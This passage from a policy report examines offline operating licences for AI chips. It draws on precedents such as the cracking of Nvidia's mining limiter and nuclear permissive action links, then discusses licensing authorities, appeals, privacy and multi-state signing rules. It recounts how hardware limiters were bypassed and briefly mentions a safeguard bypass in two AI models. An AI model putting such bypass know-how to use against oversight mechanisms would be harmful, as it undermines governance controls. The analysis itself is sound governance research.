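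Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest example of a chip that restricts one kind of work and leaves the rest alone. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that few were left for gamers. Nvidia launched its RTX 3060 card on 25 February with a limiter that cut mining speed by about half, as *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports. The limiter slowed the calculations used to mine Ethereum and some other currencies, while games were meant to run at full speed. Nvidia added limiters to other cards in May.

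The first version soon failed because Nvidia accidentally released driver software without the restriction, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia introduced a revised limiter, but in August 2021 NiceHash, a mining software company, found a way to reach 70% of full mining speed.

Most models reached full mining speed about a year after the May launch. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes much back and forth between Nvidia and hackers in that time. Several technology sites tested the unlock and found that it worked, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. The two remaining models had a newer limiter, but NiceHash recovered about 90% of their speed within weeks, as Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050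 and RTX 3080 12GB* reports.

The accidental driver release is a real example of the problem that rollback protection is meant to solve, because the driver was genuine Nvidia software and miners had good reason to keep it. The failure of later versions of the mining limiter should worry a licensing authority more, because NiceHash built the unlock into its mining program. One company's research then let every owner who installed the program unlock a card without physically modifying it.

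An attacker can also easily test ways around a limiter of this kind. The limiter has to recognise mining from how a program behaves, and a miner who changes the program can see at once whether the card has sped up. An AI chip that allowed inference but slowed training would give its owner the same feedback. Petrie's clock-cycle meter avoids this weakness because it counts all work the same way.

Even so, the limiter was of some use because it kept most of the affected cards below full speed for much of the time before Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Delaying full-speed use for a similar period would be less useful for AI chips, which owners may keep for three years or more.

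### What customers gain by cheating

The Intel and Nvidia licensing schemes are weak evidence about how well a lock would resist attack, because few customers had much reason to attack them. A business that forged an Intel activation or avoided paying for Nvidia's virtual-GPU software would have saved a licence fee and risked a lawsuit. The schemes do show that companies can issue licences, tie them to particular machines and deliver them to isolated sites.

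Miners and households had more to gain from cheating, and many cheated. A miner who defeated the original limiter doubled a card's output. Legal penalties are difficult to apply to so many people. Eskom set a fine of R6,052 for a first offence and threatened to prosecute people caught a third time, according to Daily Maverick. By January 2025 it had fined about 100,000 people, but 1.61 million of its customers' meters still needed recoding.

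Few enough AI developers have 100,000 chips that a government could watch and sue each one, if its courts have jurisdiction. But each developer could gain far more by evading the licence than a household or a miner could, and a lawsuit might come only after training had finished. Lawsuits would not deter a foreign government, so the chip's own protections would have to withstand the well-resourced attackers that O'Gara and colleagues worry about.

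## Precedents in nuclear weapons and other controlled technologies

In the late 1950s, the United States began stationing nuclear warheads with allied forces in Europe. It wanted the allies to be able to fire the weapons in a war, but only after the US president agreed. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, now called permissive action links (PALs), that prevent anyone from arming these weapons without a code. Like an offline licence, a PAL needs no network connection.

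### Control by custody

Before nuclear weapons had locks, the US government controlled them by deciding who physically held them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Military leaders objected that they might need the bombs immediately, and that crews could not rely on weapons they had never handled. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978) traces the dispute. The two sides had arranged a procedure for emergency handovers by April 1948, but the Department of Defense did not get full custody of the weapons at its own sites until 1959.

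Civilian custody was manageable while there were few weapons at a few sites in the United States. It became much harder as the military spread thousands of weapons across hundreds of sites worldwide and wanted to be able to fire them quickly.

A form of separate custody survived in US domestic air defences. State National Guards ran more than half of the active air-defence units, but their members were not Defense Department employees and so could not have custody of nuclear warheads. At each Guard site, a separate US detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads on Nike Hercules missiles. This arrangement was still in place in January 1969.

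### Why weapons in Europe needed locks

In December 1957 the NATO allies agreed to set up nuclear stockpiles in Europe. US law restricted foreign possession of American nuclear weapons, so the US government promised to keep the warheads in its "custody", a word that did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. NATO's military headquarters took it to mean that anyone without permission would have to use force to get a weapon, but according to the Pentagon history, this definition did not specify how much force.

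For some missiles, a US custodian held one launch key and an allied officer held the other. Both keys had to be in the control panel for a launch, so an ally who took the American's key could have launched the missile alone.

Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the European bases in December 1960. At one base they reportedly found an allied pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, with one young US sentry standing guard.

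Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, went with them as scientific adviser. Engineers from Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, had already briefed him on a new switch meant to prevent accidents (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). Many weapons contain sensors that prevent arming until they detect the physical conditions of flight. A demolition charge never flies, so Sandia's switch would respond to a particular series of electrical pulses instead. After the tour, Agnew realised that the switch could also keep a weapon from working until the United States sent the right code.

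In May 1961 Kennedy approved further nuclear deployments for US forces but held back new weapons meant for allied forces. A year later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options for installing locks on the weapons. Wiesner's memorandum is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

| Weapons with locks | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
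|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British systems based in the UK | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| All weapons for allied NATO forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| The same, plus US weapons committed to NATO, except those on US systems in the UK | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
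| The same, plus US weapons in the UK and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the last option, which meant American commanders would need codes too. The locks therefore restrained the US military as well as its allies. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work among the government's most urgent projects, but some tactical weapons still had no PAL in 1974.

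### How a code unlocks a weapon

The early PAL for missiles was a motorised switch inside the warhead. While it was open, it broke a circuit needed for arming. A crew member had to close it on the ground before launch by connecting a portable control box to the weapon and entering a number. For some bombs that could not easily take the switch, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

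The weapon did not need a link to headquarters, because headquarters could send the code to the crew with the order to fire, and the crew would enter it by hand. Wiesner thought the simplest version could work wherever the military could already transmit such an order.

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which physically unlock a weapon. With a permissive action link (PAL), people check that the order is genuine and the weapon checks only the enabling code, so it would accept the right code from a thief. An operating licence combines the two functions, because the chip checks the authority's signature before it adds the allowance.

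A PAL code also remains valid until someone changes it, whereas an operating licence runs out and cannot be used on the chip again. Weapons designers had no reason to meter use, since a nuclear weapon can be used only once.

### Where the codes were kept

A code offers little protection if it is stored beside the weapon. Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold the codes. Keeping them at a distant headquarters would give the president more control, but a unit that lost contact could not unlock its weapons. In an emergency, officials could give the code to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapons as ready to use as they were before the locks, but also as weakly controlled. Sandia engineers later went to Europe to help US officers set up a system for managing and releasing the codes.

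The officers also had to decide how many weapons should share a code. If 1,000 weapons had the same code, headquarters could unlock them all with a single number, but so could anyone who learned it. With a different four-digit code for each weapon, headquarters would have to send 4,000 digits and make sure each code reached the right crew. That was a serious burden for emergency radio links, some of which carried very little data. Licensing authorities can avoid this compromise because a separate licence for each of 100,000 chips fits on a memory stick, and a leaked licence is useless on any other chip.

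### Limiting guesses

Codes for permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, had to be short enough for people to send and enter under pressure. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. Someone who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours, so the lock depended on guards noticing the intruder before then.

Later PALs used six or twelve digits, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses, an intruder would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. But a crew that repeatedly entered the wrong code could disable its own weapon.

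A chip that checks public-key signatures does not need to limit guesses, because the signatures are too long for anyone to find a valid one by trial and error. The chip can safely reject any number of bad files, which matters in a large cluster, where a faulty server might send thousands of damaged licences in a day. But Petrie's variant with a string of secret bits would need a limit or an enforced wait between attempts.

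### What the locks had to withstand

Wiesner listed four aims for the locks, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- Stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon.
- Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
- Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle.
- Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

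He expected the equipment available in 1962 to give probably decisive protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a seized weapon. He thought that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Designers later buried PALs deep inside weapons and added protective layers that disabled a weapon if someone broke through them.

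In the meantime, the military planned to blow up weapons that were about to fall into enemy hands. Stevens describes troops in Europe who practised firing explosive charges attached to the outside of the weapons. Their efficiency impressed him, and he thought only afterwards about the damage to the surrounding area if they ever blew up a whole store of weapons. Destroying AI chips would be much safer, though a false alarm would still be expensive for the owner.

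A licensing scheme for chips sold abroad has to achieve something close to Wiesner's fourth aim from the start, because the buyer already has the chips. A PAL could be useful even if it only delayed an intruder until soldiers arrived, but nobody will arrive to stop a hostile owner from tampering with a chip.

### Military concern about readiness

Many officers worried that a lock might stop them from firing when the president had ordered them to. Some 1961 studies by committees led by the military or by defence officials recommended no locks at all, on the grounds that guarding the weapons was enough. The armed services also insisted on changing Sandia's name for the device from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Stevens links the change to the larger argument between civilian and military leaders over who controlled the weapons.

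Some of the early trouble with PALs came from their batteries and battery chargers, which became unreliable. Sandia sent engineers to Europe to work on them, and Stevens thinks the engineers' presence helped reduce resentment among officers who felt that civilians had imposed the locks on them. An AI licensing authority might face the same complaints over a broken licence-delivery server, even if every chip's licence check worked.

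Concern about readiness also affected how crews used other safeguards. The later B61-5 bomb had two features to prevent accidental detonation, one of which stayed locked until it received a special signal. The ageing F-4 aircraft carrying the bomb could not send this signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should enter it by hand at the same time as the PAL code. The Air Force instead had crews bypass the feature during loading, so aircraft on peacetime alert carried bombs with only one of the two protections working. Data-centre operators could similarly weaken a licensing scheme if they persuaded the authority to allow long grace periods or large reserves to cover late deliveries.

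The locks also benefited the military. In a crisis, commanders could spread locked weapons over more sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, with less risk of unauthorized use.

### The dispute over eight zeros

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles, which were kept in silos in the United States, to 00000000. Blair argued that the Air Force had worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one, and had violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order. When the House Armed Services Committee later asked about the claim, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

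Blair (2015) responded with evidence from Air Force manuals. A manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight number wheels, which crews were instructed to keep at 00000000 under normal conditions. Its launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on the panel but none for entering a different code. In the March 1978 manual, crews had to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

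Blair also quotes a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. The history describes a programme to remove the unlock code from the control centres, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. Blair dates the change to 1977.

The command's own history is strong evidence that, before then, crews had the code in their control centres and so could unlock the missiles without a message from outside. The 1973 manual and the memories of Blair and other crew members are persuasive evidence that the code was eight zeros, and the military's one-sentence denial does not explain the manual's instructions. Even if the denial is correct about the digits, the evidence that crews had the code still stands.

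Blair's critics had a better case when they argued that the Minuteman lock was not a PAL. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argued that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems". A PAL prevents a warhead from arming, while the Minuteman panel controlled whether a missile would accept a launch command. Kennedy's 1962 order applied only to weapons assigned to NATO commands. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on PALs for Minuteman until officials had considered a feasibility report. The eight zeros are therefore not evidence that the weapons in Europe had trivial codes.

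The 1977 change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch crews. It planned to let one of the two people on duty sleep, although Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along. The plan weakened the rule that two people had to watch each other near nuclear weapons, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate.

A licensing authority could repeat the mistake made with the early Minuteman system by letting a data centre stockpile years' worth of licences, even if nobody could forge them.

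### Nuclear weapons and AI chips compared

| | Nuclear weapons with PALs | AI chips with operating licences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Thousands | Potentially millions |
| Trust in the holder | Soldiers under orders, with US custodians for weapons assigned to allies | Ranges from a law-abiding company to a smuggler or hostile state |
| Physical guarding | Armed guards who answer to the government | The owner's guards, who may keep the authority out |
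| Cost of wrongly refusing permission | Forces cannot fire when ordered | Idle chips, lost income and interrupted services |
| Frequency of permission | When the authorities decide to make a weapon ready for use | Every few days for as long as the chip runs |

AI chips would need unlocking far more often than nuclear weapons do. A weapon can stay locked for its whole life without anyone suffering a loss, and its owners may never need the code outside a test. AI chips are useful only while they are running. With licences that last 6.4 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 5.7 million licences a year. If one in 10,000 failed, chips would halt about 570 times a year, interrupting the data centre's work more than once a day, whereas a nuclear force might discover the same failure rate only in an exercise.

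A single failed lock would do less harm on a chip than on a nuclear weapon. One stolen and unlocked nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so a permissive action link (PAL) has to work on every weapon. A chip licensing authority can tolerate some broken locks, because a hundred unlocked H100s are far too few for a large training run.

Secrecy is another difference. PAL designs are still largely classified, which may be acceptable to a government locking its own weapons. A foreign company buying licensed chips would want to know that the lock could not leak its data or shut down its chips for reasons unrelated to licensing. A licensing scheme would probably have to let outside experts examine the design, so its security could not depend on attackers not knowing how the lock works.

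The most useful feature to carry over from nuclear weapon locks is that permission is separate from the equipment. Kennedy's officials could decide who held the codes without redesigning the locks. A licensing authority could similarly decide how much allowance an owner may keep in reserve without redesigning the chips. It should check the size of those reserves as carefully as it tests the chips.

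Wiesner also recommended building an improved lock into all future weapons, so that the government could always choose to use it. Chip manufacturers could take the same approach by including secure memory and a protected meter before any government required licences. Adding these features later would leave years of older chips outside the scheme.

Permissive action links (PALs) protected nuclear weapons that already had fences, soldiers and a chain of command around them. AI chips do not come with those guards, so the history of PALs is little evidence of whether a lock could withstand a determined owner with unsupervised access. It gives more support for licensing chips in data centres that inspectors can visit, where anyone who tampers with a chip risks discovery.

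## Who grants, refuses and withdraws licences

A licensing authority would have great power over the companies that depend on it, because it could shut down their chips just by not signing new licences. It would not need a court order or a visit from an inspector. If each licence lasted 6.4 days and a company had none saved, the company would have less than a week to get the decision reversed.

### Four possible authorities

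The table gives a rough assessment of four candidates for the job.

| Authority | Conflict of interest | Competence | Speed | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | High, because it sells to the companies it would judge | Knows its chips well and its customers less well | Hours | High, especially from its home government |
| National regulator | Considerable if the state favours its own companies or earns money from sales | Has legal powers but may lack staff | Hours to months | High |
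| Several regulators signing together | Lower if their interests differ | Good if each checks applications separately | As slow as the last signature needed | Lower, unless allies act together |
| International body | Depends on the states that fund it | Would have to be built up | Slow, unless members let its staff decide | Mainly from its largest members |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI chips should need periodic authorisation from the "compute provider", which would put a company in charge of renewals. A chipmaker in that position would have reason to be lenient with its best customers and strict with any designing rival chips.

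Nvidia's record also raises doubts about how well a chipmaker would vet applicants. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared the company's list of more than 120 partners in China with procurement records. It found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations the United States had blacklisted for ties to China's military. The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that companies can join its partner network without receiving products from it, but did not answer questions about how it checks its partners.

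A private licensing authority might also be too cautious and refuse lawful customers to protect itself. The US rule on remote access applies only above about 760 H100s, but chip distributors have reportedly refused to supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Private ownership would not prevent political influence either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned after a push by President Trump, among others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. A government with that much influence over who runs a company could probably influence which customers the company refuses.

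A national regulator can demand records and is accountable to courts and a legislature, but it can also make poor decisions. In 2026 the US Commerce Department approved a company called New Matrix to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. New York Times reporters found its listed address empty, and corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm under US restrictions, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. The newspaper counted dozens of questionable approvals. CSIS argues that BIS, the department's export-control bureau, has too few staff and tools for its task. Operating licences would limit the damage from such mistakes, because the regulator could correct them at the next renewal.

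The H200 sales also gave the US government a financial interest, since Trump allowed them on condition that the government received 25% of the revenue. If it also issued the operating licences, it could lose future income each time it refused a good customer.

### What several signatures change

When several regulators share the power to sign a licence, whether it is valid depends on how many signatures the chip requires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them.

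Suppose three regulators make mistakes independently, and each refuses 2% of the applications it should approve and approves 2% of those it should refuse.

| Signatures needed | Good applications refused | Bad applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

If any one signature is enough, a government cannot shut down a company out of spite, because the company can go to another signatory. But a smuggler can do the same, so if China were one of three signatories, a chip smuggled into China would run on a licence signed by the Chinese government. The arrangement that best reassures a foreign buyer would therefore be nearly useless for enforcing export controls against that buyer's country.

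Requiring signatures from two of the three regulators is a reasonable compromise in theory, but governments do not make decisions independently. Two close allies might both refuse a licence to the same rival, and the third regulator could not grant it alone.

An international body could employ its own experts and apply the same rules to everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one model for overseeing the chip supply chain. But an AI agency would have to start work without dependable equipment. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, including on-chip meters and locks, are the least mature.

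A national regulator with an independent appeals panel looks like the most practical licensing authority for chips used domestically. For chips sold abroad, at least one signatory to the licence should be a state the buyer trusts, though the seller's government would then lose some control. Chipmakers are better suited to delivering licence files than to deciding who gets them.

### A fair procedure for refusals

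The United States has already stopped a major AI product at very short notice without a lock built into the chips. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to act.

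The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the order. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic regained permission in stages and restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. The stoppage lasted 19 days, about as long as three 6.4-day licences.

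The table compares what the owner of licensed chips would need with what US export-control law provides.

| Safeguard | US export-control law | What chip owners would need |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds for refusal | Published review policies, often broad | Specific grounds, such as missing chips or a failed inspection |
| Notice | Normally reasons and 20 days to respond before a refusal; officials can revoke an existing export licence without notice | A warning before the last licence runs out, except in an emergency |
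| Appeal | To the head of the agency that made the decision, with little review by the courts | An independent panel that can rule before the chips stop |
| Emergency renewal | No procedure designed for machines already in use | Short licences during an appeal or a fault at the authority |
| Liability for wrongful stoppage | No compensation scheme for mistaken refusals | Payment for the time that chips stood idle |
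| Limits on abuse | Foreign policy is a lawful reason to restrict exports; officials consider human rights abuses abroad | A ban on refusals meant to win trade concessions or silence critics |

Export-control law provides some notice and a form of appeal, but its timetable suits goods that have not yet shipped. It allows 20 days for a response, which is longer than three 6.4-day licences, so the chips could stop working before the owner had finished responding. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most licensing decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. Congress has considered this problem for chips, and CSIS notes that the original Chip Security Act barred features that could disable a chip without due process.

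Other countries' laws may not offer a ready model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully specified when a stopped system may start again. A licensing law should state what an owner has to fix and how soon the authority must then sign a licence.

Emergency renewal would matter most in practice. The authority could sign one-day licences while an appeal was pending. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about 3.4% of a 10^26 FLOP training run each day, so a ten-day appeal would allow about a third of a run. That seems tolerable in a dispute over paperwork, but not if the authority has evidence that the run is dangerous. In that case, the authority could refuse renewal at once and explain its reasons to the appeals panel within a day or two.

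A mistake that left 100,000 H100s idle for 20 days would cost their owner $96 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. If the licensing office had to pay that bill, its officials might approve applications they should refuse. A separate public fund would protect owners without giving officials that incentive, and it could recover the money from a chipmaker if faulty hardware had caused the stoppage.

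Petrie argued in 2024 that firmware and hardware versions of offline licensing share the same legal requirements and approval mechanism. Legislators could therefore decide who grants, refuses and withdraws licences without waiting for better chips.

### Trade leverage and domestic repression

Governments already bargain over access to AI chips. In January 2026, soon after the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing restricted imports to "special" circumstances such as university research. Some observers thought this would preserve China's flexibility in trade talks, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had defended the sales by arguing that dependence on American hardware could discourage Chinese companies from developing their own.

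Operating licences would make that dependence much more dangerous for the buyer. Chinese firms had ordered about two million H200s for 2026. If the United States withdrew export licences, those firms would lose future deliveries but could keep using the chips they had, whereas withdrawing operating licences would stop every installed chip within weeks. Trade negotiators would be strongly tempted to use that threat, so the law would have to exclude them from licensing decisions. An outside auditor could check the reasons for each refusal, but a government determined to use the threat could invent a security concern.

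A government could also misuse licences within its own country. It might delay renewals for a university that had criticised it, or approve only AI models that repeated official views. The simple licence in Petrie's firmware design cannot distinguish one model from another, but Petrie suggests that later versions could permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads. That would partly solve the problem of telling training from inference, but it would also let the authority choose which models may run.

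Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reply that a determined government can already do this without locks in chips, by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and ordering them to monitor and control their customers. They would also put the mechanism only in data-centre chips, not in personal devices. This is a fair answer to the claim that chip licensing would create a wholly new power, but a power that is easier to use may be used more often. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by some of the same people, concedes that whoever sets a chip's rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over its use.

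A chip could limit that power by always allowing some work without a licence. The same paper suggests permitting any computation on a sufficiently small cluster, and larger workloads that authorities had permanently approved as safe. Under such a rule, a newspaper with 100 H100s or a hospital running an approved model could carry on after being refused a licence. The chips would need a reliable way to detect whether they were secretly part of a larger cluster. The permission would also have to be impossible to withdraw, so the authority could not force owners to fix a flaw in it, or to stop running an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous.

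### What an application reveals

A basic offline licence requires a chip owner to disclose very little. Petrie and colleagues say their design would never "phone home" without the owner's permission and review. Nearly all the information would travel from the regulator to the chip, and owners could compile the firmware themselves from published code. Continuous monitoring would instead collect data on the chips' activity throughout the day.

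A licence application can reveal much more than the licence itself. To decide whether to approve a training run, an official may want to know who owns the chips, where they are, what the model is for and when training will start. One office could hold the plans of every leading developer in the country, which would be valuable to spies, thieves and any official hoping to work for a competitor.

The number of licence requests lets the authority estimate how many chips a site is running, even if the requests contain no other details. A site that runs 50,000 chips on 6.4-day licences needs about 7,800 new licences a day. If that number doubled, the authority could infer that another 50,000 chips had started work, although it would not know whether they were training a model or serving customers.

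Rohlf (2024), a sceptic who compares chip licensing to the digital locks on films and music, expected chips to report their use to whoever granted the licence. Offline licensing does not require such reports, but an authority that wanted proof that owners were not stockpiling would ask for them, which would bring the scheme closer to what Rohlf described.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, claimed that chips able to check rules themselves would remove the need for central registries, location checks and inspections. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that governments would still have to track chips to some extent and inspect some of them, because nobody could fully trust the protection against tampering.

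A scheme could still collect less information. One office could check an owner's identity and plans, then send the signing office only a list of approved device IDs. For location, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that times signals to a known server without identifying itself, then reports only that it is in a permitted area. These measures would make offline licensing considerably more private than continuous monitoring, provided the law stopped officials from asking applicants for more information each year.

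### China's complaint about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. In April 2025 the United States restricted its sale, and in July Nvidia said it would resume deliveries. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called "backdoor security risks".

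TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which gave two reasons for concern. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was "mature". The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to submit supporting documents. The quoted statement included no technical evidence of a back door in the H20.

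A social media account linked to Chinese state television went further, claiming that hardware back doors could let someone shut the chip down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors and called cybersecurity critically important, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. When Nvidia publicly warned in August that hackers could exploit kill switches, it was both reassuring Chinese customers and opposing new requirements in Washington.

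Supporters of hardware controls reply that an open mechanism differs from a hidden one. Petrie and colleagues would publish the full design of the secure processor and its enclosure so that outsiders could look for back doors. Buyers would also know before purchase who signs the licences and what happens when they expire.

Publishing a chip's design rebuts the accusation that it contains a secret back door, provided buyers can confirm that the finished chips match the design. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs watch production together and take apart a random sample of chips. If inspectors sampled one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips.

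But being open about how the lock works would not satisfy a buyer who objects to having one at all. China's regulator worried that someone abroad could turn the chips off, and an operating licence signed in Washington would confirm that this was possible. A fully documented lock might even put off more customers than rumours of one did. Nvidia's point about hackers also still applies, because an attacker who destroyed the signing keys could stop even air-gapped chips.

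Even allies may object to depending on American permission. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about US control through its software. It also cites the Clipper chip, a US plan in the 1990s for encryption hardware with keys the government could access. Foreign companies responded by selling alternatives advertised as more private. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives, which would help a licensing scheme at first but also give other countries a strong reason to develop their own chips.

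### Rules that no state can change alone

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the design that puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, are meant to make such controls acceptable to rival states. The processor would enforce a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and would accept new rules only if an agreed group of states signed them. The rules would apply to every chip alike, whereas an operating licence lets an authority single out one owner. Aarne and Petrie regard licences as an optional addition to flexHEG and warn that governments could abuse them.

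In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major state or bloc in the group must sign a change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and chips lock down if they have not received a new set by then. This forces owners to install updates, but it also creates a crisis whenever the states cannot agree. Aarne and Petrie therefore allow a smaller number of signatories, such as a majority, to extend the existing rules.

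Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are the three signatories. If China rejects a new limit on training, the United States and the European Union can extend the old rules, and everyone's chips keep working. If two of the three refuse to sign an extension, all the chips stop within three months. Those two could use this threat to extract concessions from the third, although their own chips would stop too.

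Letting any single signatory extend the rules would prevent this but would make cheating easier. A state could agree to a stricter rule in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state could not approve two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to further research.

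Giving every major state a veto over rule changes would let each one block rules aimed at its own industry. It would also let the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules could become. An urgent new limit could fail because one government thought the danger was exaggerated or had a project that the limit would stop.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "pause button" based on operating licences. A national regulator or treaty body would normally renew each chip's computing budget automatically, but would stop renewing it if training became too dangerous. If every state had to sign the licences, any one of them could pause AI development worldwide by refusing. If one signature were enough, a pause would need unanimous support, because a single government could keep everyone's chips running.

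*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives more power to technical experts. If its technical body could not verify that chips were not being used for prohibited training, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. In return, countries that accepted supervision could keep using AI chips for permitted work.

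### Whether states would accept a foreign veto

Few governments would willingly let a rival stop their computers, but some might agree if they could stop the rival's computers too. Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI hardware. They expect the blocs would rarely use this power, and that it would mainly help countries that were behind in AI persuade the leading countries to slow down or share their technology.

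Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rivals would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe, then breaking it pays only if:

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1

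With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the first side to break the agreement would need more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would be enough.

The result also depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.5, the 74% threshold would fall to 61%, because a state would risk less by racing. Governments probably prefer coming second to a disaster that harms everyone, so the agreement may be less stable than originally calculated.

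Locks in the chips could raise or lower a state's chance of winning by breaking the agreement. A state that broke it openly would lose its licences and might soon have to stop training. A state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and refuse to sign any change that would lift those restrictions. Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based only on verification might be more stable, since each side could respond as soon as it caught the other cheating.

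Commercial benefits might persuade some countries to join. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a greater obstacle than technology. It suggests that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to several national ones, and that development banks could pay for trials in public services such as health systems. A late licence could disrupt care at a hospital in such a trial. Subsidies might attract a country with few chips, but they would do little to reassure China or the United States about chips used for defence.

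A cautious state would probably insist on a reserve of licences in case its rivals refused to sign new ones. A 32-day reserve would give diplomats time to settle the dispute, but it would also let a cluster of 100,000 H100s finish a 10^26 FLOP training run.

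## What it would take to adopt offline licensing

Even after governments agree on who signs licences, the scheme controls only chips that check for a licence. No AI chip now in use is known to do this. How quickly that could change depends first on which chips a government can reach.

### Which chips a scheme could cover

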